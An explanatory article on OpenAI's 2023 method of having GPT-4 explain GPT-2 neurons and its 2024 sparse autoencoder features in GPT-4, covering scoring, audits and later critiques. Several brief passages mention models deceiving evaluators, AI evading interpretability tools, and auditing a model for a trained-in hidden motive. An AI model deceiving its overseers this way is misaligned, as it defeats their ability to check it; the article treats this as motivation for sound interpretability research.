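# OpenAI's posts on explaining GPT-2 neurons (2023) and extracting concepts from GPT-4 (2024)

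## What was OpenAI trying to do in these two posts?

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published two posts on this subject about a year apart. Both are about large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, and OpenAI starts both by admitting that its researchers understood very little about how these models work internally.

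In May 2023 OpenAI described how it had used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron responds to, then predicted the neuron's behaviour from the explanation alone. OpenAI scored each explanation by how closely the prediction matched the neuron's actual behaviour. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 9 May 2023) gives the technical account and shares its title with the post. OpenAI also released the explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, a web viewer for them, and code for running the procedure with models available to outside developers.

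In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), published on 6 June 2024, OpenAI studied GPT-4 itself. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few active units out of a very large set, in this case 16 million. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) gave the technical details in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which also appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. OpenAI released code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for the units found in both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders could look at GPT-4's units but could not experiment with them. Readers can still browse the GPT-2 autoencoders in 2026 through Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024).

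### From a sentence to activations

Before a language model can process text, software cuts it into tokens. OpenAI defines a token as something that can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. The lesson *LLMs don't read words. They read chunks* shows that, for GPT-4, the sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." becomes 13 tokens, one for each of the eleven words, one for the comma and one for the full stop.

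The model predicts the next token in a series of steps, which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) summarize in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, so the vector at "ticket" can include information about "train". The other part, called the MLP, contains the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

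A neuron is a small calculation. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In symbols, a = f(w · x + b), where x is the incoming vector and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token. Suppose a neuron responds to full stops, an example OpenAI used in 2023. On the Tokyo sentence, its activation would be close to zero for the first twelve tokens and high for the last. Someone who saw the same pattern across many texts would be fairly confident in labelling the neuron "full stops". GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, so 13 tokens produce almost four million activations.

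The vector that runs through all the layers is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier layer. The stream is small for the amount of information it carries, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

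There is also no reason to expect any one of those numbers, such as the 500th, to mean anything by itself. One could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, rotate the weights that touch it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A neuron is a better candidate because the function f acts on each neuron's total separately. This makes neurons the natural place to start, and OpenAI labelled them in 2023. In 2024 it used the residual stream as its input, where it first had to find the meaningful directions.

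### Why outputs are not enough

In the 2023 post, OpenAI said that judging a model by what it writes, as most people do, might not reveal whether it is using biased shortcuts or being deceptive.

Testing can miss a biased shortcut because the shortcut often gives an acceptable answer. For example, a model that rates job applications might have learned to associate certain surnames with poor performance, even though most of its ratings look reasonable. To catch this bias, a tester would have to think of submitting the same application under two names. Testers can do this for biases they already suspect, and researchers hope interpretability will also reveal some that nobody suspected.

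Deception is the harder case, because the model's output is itself the evidence in doubt. Companies commonly train chatbots by having people rate answers, then adjusting the model towards answers that rate well. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu warned that as tasks become too difficult for people to judge, a model trained this way might learn to produce what its evaluators want to hear instead of the truth. Asking such a model more questions would only produce more doubtful answers, but its internal activity would at least be a separate source of evidence. In the 2023 post, OpenAI said it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment, but that its techniques were a long way from surfacing dishonesty.

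### Reading neurons by hand

OpenAI had a team studying the inner workings of neural networks well before 2023. The team was called Clarity and led by Chris Olah, and much of its work was on vision models. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, are worth serious study. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons.

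The work was slow. To show that one family of neurons detects curves, Olah and colleagues put together seven lines of evidence. They collected the photographs that activated the neurons most, generated images designed to activate them, tested drawn curves at many angles, and traced the weights leading in and out. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it largely mimicked the original. After thousands of hours studying neurons, they came to believe that the typical neuron is understandable. To speed up the work, the team built OpenAI's *Microscope*, which The Decoder dates to April 2020. It is a collection of pictures of every neuron in several vision models, and it cut the time needed to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds.

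Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the thinking behind this programme in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges with Olah. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that people could translate a network into something like readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, if they put in the effort to inspect every neuron. The most important use would be auditing a model before release. The team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. Hubinger added that all this would work only if the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

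The best early evidence that the approach could find real problems came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described a CLIP neuron that responded to Spider-Man, whether as a costume, a drawing or the written word "spider". OpenAI also reported a "Middle East" neuron with an association with terrorism, and an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America. A finance neuron responded to both piggy banks and written dollar signs. The researchers identified this weakness by studying the neuron, then confirmed it by exploiting the neuron to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

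But many neurons do not have one meaning. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked, and it was not responding to something that cats and cars have in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic. They are hard to label, and they also make it hard to trace how a network computes something, because that requires following the connections between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between meanings, and they can't be considered one at a time.

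OpenAI's researchers also had the opposite problem when they searched CLIP for a San Francisco neuron and never found one, even though the model could often recognise that a photograph showed the city. They suspected the information was spread across many neurons, perhaps as a direction in the space of activations.

The leading explanation for both problems is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen. In one experiment, the researchers trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it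 stored extra ones by giving them directions that partly overlapped. Overlap causes errors because the presence of one feature looks like a faint trace of others, but the errors stay small because rare features seldom occur together. Superposition works even better in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which have room for an enormous number of directions that barely overlap. The researchers said it was very unclear how far their results carry over from toy networks to real ones, though they did observe that neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

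The number of neurons is another obstacle. Spending ten minutes on each neuron in GPT-2 XL would take one person about 51,000 hours, or some 25 years of full-time work, and Olah's team spent far more than ten minutes on a curve detector. GPT-2 XL is also small. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), while OpenAI in 2023 was concerned with networks that have tens or hundreds of billions.

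### The third pillar

By December 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, a rival company, but some of his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Bills and colleagues credit Cammarata with the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons.

OpenAI presented this idea as part of a larger plan for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. In August 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu had set out OpenAI's approach under three pillars. The first was "training AI systems using human feedback", the rating method described above. The second was "training AI systems to assist human evaluation", for instance by having a model criticize an answer so that a person can spot its flaws. The third was "training AI systems to do alignment research". OpenAI said in the 2023 post that the work was part of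 this third pillar and that the goal was to automate alignment research itself.

OpenAI wanted to automate alignment research because nobody knew a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and it thought finding one was likely to be very difficult. It might be easier to build a system that does alignment research faster and better than people can, and have people review the research instead of producing it. This plan depends on reviewing research being much easier than producing it, and on a research assistant with roughly human ability in a few fields being easier to align than a general system far beyond human ability. Leike, Schulman and Wu believed both assumptions, but conceded that the second might be wrong, in which case even the least capable models able to help could be too dangerous to rely on.

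Interpretability had only a marginal place in this plan, appearing in the list of limitations as an area in which OpenAI was "currently underinvested". Less than nine months later, OpenAI used it to showcase the third pillar. Labelling neurons was a natural choice because its inputs and outputs are text, which suits a language model, and because the work divides into hundreds of thousands of small, independent tasks.

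The 2023 method automated more than the plan called for. Leike, Schulman and Wu had pictured human researchers reviewing the work of AI systems, but GPT-4 also made the predictions used to score each explanation. Contractors wrote and evaluated some explanations for comparison, but no person reviewed all 307,200.

OpenAI found the approach promising because it "scales with the pace of AI development," meaning that better models should write better explanations. This seems right, but the same progress also produces larger networks to explain. The method can catch up only if explanations improve faster than networks become harder to explain.

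### Looking for better units

In 2023, OpenAI tried to automate the labelling of GPT-2's neurons. It acknowledged that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a concept for which people have no word. A better explainer cannot do much about a neuron that has no single meaning, so in the 2024 work OpenAI looked for units other than neurons that would be easier to label.

OpenAI explained the need for such units by comparing neural networks with cars. Engineers can design, assess and fix a car using the specifications of its components. People design only the training procedure for a neural network, and the resulting network doesn't come with specifications for its parts. Neurons make poor components partly because their activity is dense, meaning that a great many of them are active on any input. Concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are relevant to any given text. The Tokyo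 sentence, for example, involves travel, a purchase, a city and a polite request, but not chess, volcanoes or almost anything else a language model has learned about. A good set of units should also be sparse, with a handful active on any given text and the rest at zero. A sparse autoencoder imposes that pattern on the model's activations. OpenAI called the resulting units "features" and defined them as patterns of activity that it hoped people could interpret.

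Six people, including Leike, Wu and Leo Gao, are authors of both technical papers, so the method changed largely because one group changed its mind about where to look. Gao and colleagues credit the 2024 project to the interpretability group within Superalignment, OpenAI's team for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The second post doesn't mention the three pillars or automating research. OpenAI's near-term aim was more practical. It hoped the features would help monitor and steer language models, and planned to test this in its frontier models.

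## How did GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, and were the explanations right?

OpenAI's 2023 method had three steps: explain, simulate and score. To find examples for the first step, OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training data through GPT-2. It then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, according to Lee and colleagues, who later tried to improve the prompt. Each token appeared on its own line with its activation beside it. GPT-4 replied with a phrase such as "days of the week" or "color-related words". Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI used the strongest excerpts because they led to better explanations than random ones. Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to explain.

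In the second step, GPT-4 acted as the simulator. It predicted an activation for every token in excerpts that the explainer had not seen, working only from the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the usual test had ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts half of every activation still scores 1. This is reasonable, because nobody could tell from the phrase "days of the week" whether the activation on "Wednesday" should be 2 or 20.

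OpenAI also had a more demanding test, the ablation score. Here the researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running, and measured how much GPT-2's own predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

In this formula, m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, meaning its probabilities for the next token at each position. The term m(x, n = s(x)) is the output when the simulated activations replace those of neuron n, and m(x, n = μ) is the output when the neuron stays fixed at its average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over texts. An explanation scores 1 if the swap leaves GPT-2's output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations are no better than the fixed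 average. The ablation score takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

Because GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and used them to simulate the neurons, an explanation might score well through some quirk of wording that means nothing to a person. OpenAI checked this by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

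### Most neurons scored poorly

OpenAI said that the "vast majority" of its explanations scored poorly. It reported over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700. Both counts are less than 1% of the 307,200 neurons. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 explain randomly chosen neurons with OpenAI's prompt, the average score was about 0.12, though they used the weaker GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

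OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones. Bills and colleagues found some of the less obvious neurons themselves. They mention neurons that respond to similes and one that responds to breaks in a pattern.

Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the model being explained grew, which is a serious problem for a method meant to eventually explain OpenAI's largest models. Larger explainer models wrote better explanations, but Atkinson and Feucht describe that improvement as slow. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than human contractors, which OpenAI took as a sign that there was room to improve.

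OpenAI found three ways to raise the scores. The first was to ask GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, check the neuron's activations on them, and have GPT-4 revise the explanation. The second was to use a more capable model to write the explanations. The third was to train the subject model with a different activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. The third method can't be used on an existing model because it requires training a new one.

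The researchers got a much larger improvement by explaining directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. Leo Gao searched for directions that would be easy to explain. He started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. He then held the simulated values fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them. He repeated this many times. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this gap is expected, because the search optimized the same score that OpenAI reported. But the result suggested that neurons were the wrong units to explain, and in 2024 OpenAI turned to sparse autoencoder latents instead.

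OpenAI acknowledged that even a good explanation describes which text activates a neuron, but not what the neuron then does to the model's output. A neuron that responds to full stops might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help the model count sentences. GPT-4 also didn't explain what causes the neuron to activate, so a high-scoring explanation could describe a correlation that breaks down on unfamiliar text.

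By OpenAI's own measure, the post's title, "Language models can explain neurons in language models", is therefore true for only a small minority of GPT-2's neurons, and only if explaining a neuron means describing the text that activates it most.

### How "stop" can get a perfect score

Even this narrow claim depends on the score being a good test of an explanation, and Gao found a neuron that made him doubt that it was. The neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" but doesn't activate on most other uses of "stop", yet the explanation "stop" scores highly. Bills and colleagues credit Gao with being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. In their 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the 2023 score depends too much on recall (the share of the neuron's activity that the explanation covers) and too little on precision (the share of text fitting the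 explanation that activates the neuron).

For illustration, suppose the neuron's activation is 1 on an excerpt containing "don't stop" and 0 on everything else, and the simulator predicts 1 wherever "stop" appears. The usual test has five top excerpts, which all contain "don't stop", and five random ones, which probably don't contain "stop". In that case, the simulator gets all ten right and the explanation scores a perfect 1.

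A fairer test might have 20 excerpts:

| Excerpts | Real activation | Predicted from "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with "don't stop" | 1 | 1 |
| 5 with "bus stop" | 0 | 1 |
| 10 with neither | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is now about 0.58. Recall is still perfect, but precision is 0.5, because the neuron activates on only five of the ten excerpts that fit the explanation. OpenAI's actual score compares tokens rather than whole excerpts. With 64-token excerpts, the same five mistakes would lower the correlation only to about 0.71, because the score would also include more than a thousand tokens on which the simulator correctly predicted no activation.

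Random excerpts rarely reveal this kind of error. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "stop" in a phrase the neuron ignores, the chance that five random excerpts include at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues make the same argument using a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001".

### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested how common such errors were among the highest-scoring explanations. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8.

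To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and use each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed the bad ones.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and the F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information. But among these 300 neurons, a higher score from OpenAI did not mean a better result in the audit (the correlation was −0.1).

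The recall figure is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had only claimed to account for a neuron's strongest activations. The same rule made the precision test lenient, since even the weakest activation counted as a success, but the neurons still failed to activate on more than a third of the examples that fit their explanations.

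The second half of the audit tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead. Huang and colleagues ran swaps like this on groups of neurons that GPT-4 had linked to the relevant concept, using tasks such as changing a verb's tense, comparing numbers and naming a country's capital.

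On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as groups of random neurons. Neurons labelled as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons the researchers picked by directly measuring which ones activated on the relevant tokens. GPT-4's explanations had therefore failed to identify some of the relevant neurons. The researchers also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed GPT-2's behaviour, but that might be because no neuron matters much alone, rather than because the explanations were wrong.

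Huang and colleagues also questioned whether English is a suitable medium for explanations. One of GPT-4's explanations was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both. In conversation, people resolve such ambiguities by asking each other, but someone reading a stored explanation can't do that. A more restricted form of English might help, but readers would need training to interpret it, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might then be better.

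This objection seems right for uses that need exact definitions, such as editing a model. It matters less for someone who only wants a rough idea of where to look, and Huang and colleagues agree that the explanations can be useful for exploring hypotheses.

### Cheaper and stricter tests

Later researchers kept the basic idea of explaining a unit and then testing the explanation. Much of their work has gone into the test.

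Cost was the first obstacle. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own pipeline could do it for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, an open model. Most of the savings came from giving the scorer easier tasks. In "detection", the scorer is given several excerpts and picks those that should activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it is given excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. The average of these scores correlated at 0.61 with OpenAI's simulation score.

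Both tests treat an explanation as a classifier, so they can penalize poor precision. But EleutherAI acknowledged that the tests still favor recall, because random counterexamples are too easy to reject. A random excerpt is no more likely to contain "bus stop" in a detection test than in OpenAI's test. When the researchers instead had a model write sentences to fit each explanation, the sentences for many explanations did not activate the corresponding latent.

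Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended this work and added a test of a latent's effect on the output, which begins to address OpenAI's concern about ignoring downstream effects. They describe a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. To score an explanation of such a latent, they intervene on it, have the model generate text, and measure how much easier the intervention makes it to guess the explanation from that text.

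Researchers have also tested the scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 18 metrics and found that many common ones fail basic checks. The practices that failed included OpenAI's mix of top and random excerpts and looking only at inputs with high activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so a high average score isn't by itself evidence that researchers have found something the model learned.

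Human judges can make the same mistake as GPT-4 if they see only the strongest examples. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted people to judge explanations across a neuron's whole range of activity, but labelling every image in their dataset would have cost about $600 per explanation. They instead picked the most informative images, corrected the result for this uneven selection, and combined raters' answers using a statistical model of their mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations*, a later version of the study, puts the total saving at about 40-fold. In the 2025 study, weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", were the best explanations, ahead of those written by language models. Both versions cover only vision networks, so this ranking may not hold for text.

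Methods for writing explanations have changed too. OpenAI had hoped that models would one day "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as researchers do. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) does roughly this. It writes pairs of matched prompts to test competing explanations, then analyses the failures and revises. It can also keep several explanations for a polysemantic unit. In one experiment, it recovered neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand. However, it needs many language model calls for every unit. One-shot labelling remains common, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) still describes invented and overly general explanations as widespread.

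### Explaining a whole activation

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that starts from the model's entire state at one token instead of a single unit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a vector from the residual stream into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from only that text. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 paper, also worked on this one. In both methods, an explanation is good if another model can recover the activity from it, but OpenAI only prompted GPT-4, while Anthropic trained its models directly on how well the vector was recovered.

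Anthropic has found a practical use for these explanations. An early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the explanations long before the model replied, which led researchers to faulty training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a model, without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

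The explanations also contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found that, for each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Yet a second model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. A claim that the text doesn't support could still correctly describe the model's internal state, such as a guess about the user, but that is hard to check.

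Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked at why training doesn't remove the false claims. He changed specific claims in the explanations one at a time, and the rebuilt vector got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. He considers this a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter, but it suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on the gist of an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. The text may still describe the activation wrongly, just as "stop" was enough to predict ten excerpts without being the right explanation. Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods before relying on it.

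## How did OpenAI find 16 million features in GPT-4, and how much of the model do they capture?

In the 2023 work, Gao searched for easily explained directions and found some that scored much higher than single neurons, but the search handled one direction at a time and needed GPT-4 at every step. A sparse autoencoder can find millions of directions in one training run, without a language model scoring them. It is trained only to rebuild GPT-4's activations from a few latents at a time, and researchers hope that the most efficient way to do this is to give each recurring concept its own latent.

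### From one vector to a few latents

The autoencoder's input is x, the residual stream vector at one token. Its encoder compares x with a large set of learned directions, one for each latent, and calculates how strongly x points along each of them. Most latents end up at zero. The decoder has its own direction for each latent. It multiplies these directions by the latents' activations and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of x. The standard version before OpenAI's paper was:

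z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here z is the list of latent activations, and W_enc and W_dec contain the encoder's and decoder's directions. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector b_pre is a learned constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and b_enc adjusts how easily each latent activates. Training changes all of these to minimize a loss:

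loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents' activations, where λ is a constant that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, training would not push the autoencoder to use only a few latents.

The reconstruction at "Tokyo" in the train-ticket sentence might ideally be x̂ = b_pre + 9 × (Japanese cities) + 4 × (destinations) + 2 × (polite requests), with every other latent at zero. The labels here are invented. Training produces only the directions, and people or language models have to work out what each one means from the text that activates it.

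The L1 penalty also makes every activation a little too small, because this lowers the autoencoder's loss. Suppose only one latent is active, its direction has length 1, its ideal activation is 10, and λ is 2. If its actual activation is z, the loss is (10 − z)² + 2z, which is lowest at z = 9. A latent with an ideal activation of 1 or less would not activate at all.

Gao and colleagues avoided this by using TopK, a rule from 2013 that keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

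z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The loss is now just the reconstruction error. With k = 32, each token gets 32 active latents, so researchers can set the sparsity directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and searched for the activations that best reconstructed x. The activations tended to rise in the ReLU autoencoders but not in the TopK ones. TopK also had a lower error than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with the number of latents. TopK's main drawback is that it gives a comma as many latents as a technical term, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is probably not ideal.

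### Keeping latents alive

A latent that is never among the top k contributes nothing to x̂, so training on the reconstruction error can't improve it. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. When they trained an autoencoder with about two million latents on GPT-2 small without trying to prevent this, up to 90% of the latents died, wasting most of the computing power spent on the autoencoder.

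One of the two remedies OpenAI found is to start each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially detects the same pattern it adds to the reconstruction. Training can then move the two directions apart.

The other remedy is an extra term in the loss. The active latents' reconstruction, x̂, leaves an error, e = x − x̂. The training procedure uses the dead latents that came closest to activating, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct e. It then adds the error in this second reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This pushes dead latents to represent what the active ones miss, and it increases training compute by only about 10%. With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

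### The GPT-4 run and the scaling law

OpenAI took the activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The researchers expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialized for predicting the next token. They used 64-token excerpts and trained the largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens.

They also trained many smaller autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of latents, n, and the number active at once, k:

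L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the normalized error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. At k = 32, the formula reduces to roughly:

L ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Under the fitted law, going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million cuts the error from about 0.42 to 0.30. The law's second term keeps the error above about 0.20, however many latents are added. These figures are calculated from the law and are not measurements OpenAI reported. The law describes autoencoders trained until they stop improving, but OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent one that far.

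The floor surprised the researchers, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could in principle rebuild any vector perfectly. They suspect that part of GPT-4's activity has little structure, like random noise, and that extra latents barely help reconstruct it. The floor falls somewhat as k rises.

A more serious problem is that larger subject models need more latents to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly as latents are added. OpenAI had found a similar problem in 2023, when explanation scores fell as the subject model grew.

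### Four measures of quality

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful latents. An autoencoder with enough latents could assign one to every possible vector and reconstruct each vector perfectly with k = 1, but it would be no more informative than a lookup table. Gao and colleagues therefore measured quality in four other ways.

OpenAI first measured downstream loss, or how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced its residual stream. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity. But with this replacement, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

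These two results are compatible because the fidelity score compares the autoencoder with a very weak alternative, setting the whole residual stream to zero:

fidelity = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose GPT-4's normal loss is 2, and replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12. A fidelity of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18. The extra 0.18 is small compared with the increase of 10 from zeros, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with additional compute that 0.18 could be the difference between a model and one trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison, which does seem much more informative. Neither number measures the share of GPT-4's concepts that the autoencoder found, and nobody knows how to measure that.

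The second measure tested whether the autoencoder had found features that people would expect. The researchers put together 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in a particular language or whether a named person is a journalist. For each task, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer. The GPT-4 autoencoders beat the best single numbers in the residual stream, which had an average loss of 0.600. That isn't a demanding baseline, since giving both answers a 50% probability on every question results in a loss of 0.693. The researchers also said the measure was noisy and depended on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

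Gao and colleagues report results for the other two measures only on GPT-2 small. One was whether simple patterns of tokens, with wildcards allowed, could predict when a latent activates. They used these crude explanations because checking the precision of English ones with GPT-4 was too expensive, and they had seen from the "don't stop" neuron what happens when precision goes unchecked. The results varied widely. The patterns for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while those for another had 0.06 and 0.05. They then ran GPT-2 using activations predicted from the patterns. At best, it did better than a model that looks only at the previous token, but Gao and colleagues note that most of the autoencoder's reconstruction remained unexplained.

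The last measure was the sparsity of ablation effects. If a latent stands for one concept, removing it should mainly affect a limited set of predictions. The researchers removed latents one at a time and recorded the change in GPT-2's score for every possible token at 16 positions. They summarized the changes as an effective number of affected scores, which is 1 if a single score changes and equals the total number of scores if all change equally. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing a single number from the residual stream. This is a clear improvement, but GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 10% is still equivalent to about 5,000 affected scores per position.

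More latents generally improved all four measures. Raising k made latents harder to explain with simple patterns but made their effects on the output sparser.

### What OpenAI conceded

The best latents Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 include some that respond to the same concept in several languages and others that respond to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. The post's main example is a latent that responds to phrases about people or things being flawed. The researchers also found a latent for profanity in GPT-2, and setting its activation below zero made the model swear much less.

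OpenAI said that many latents had no clear pattern, or also activated on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. According to the paper, a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. OpenAI also had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right.

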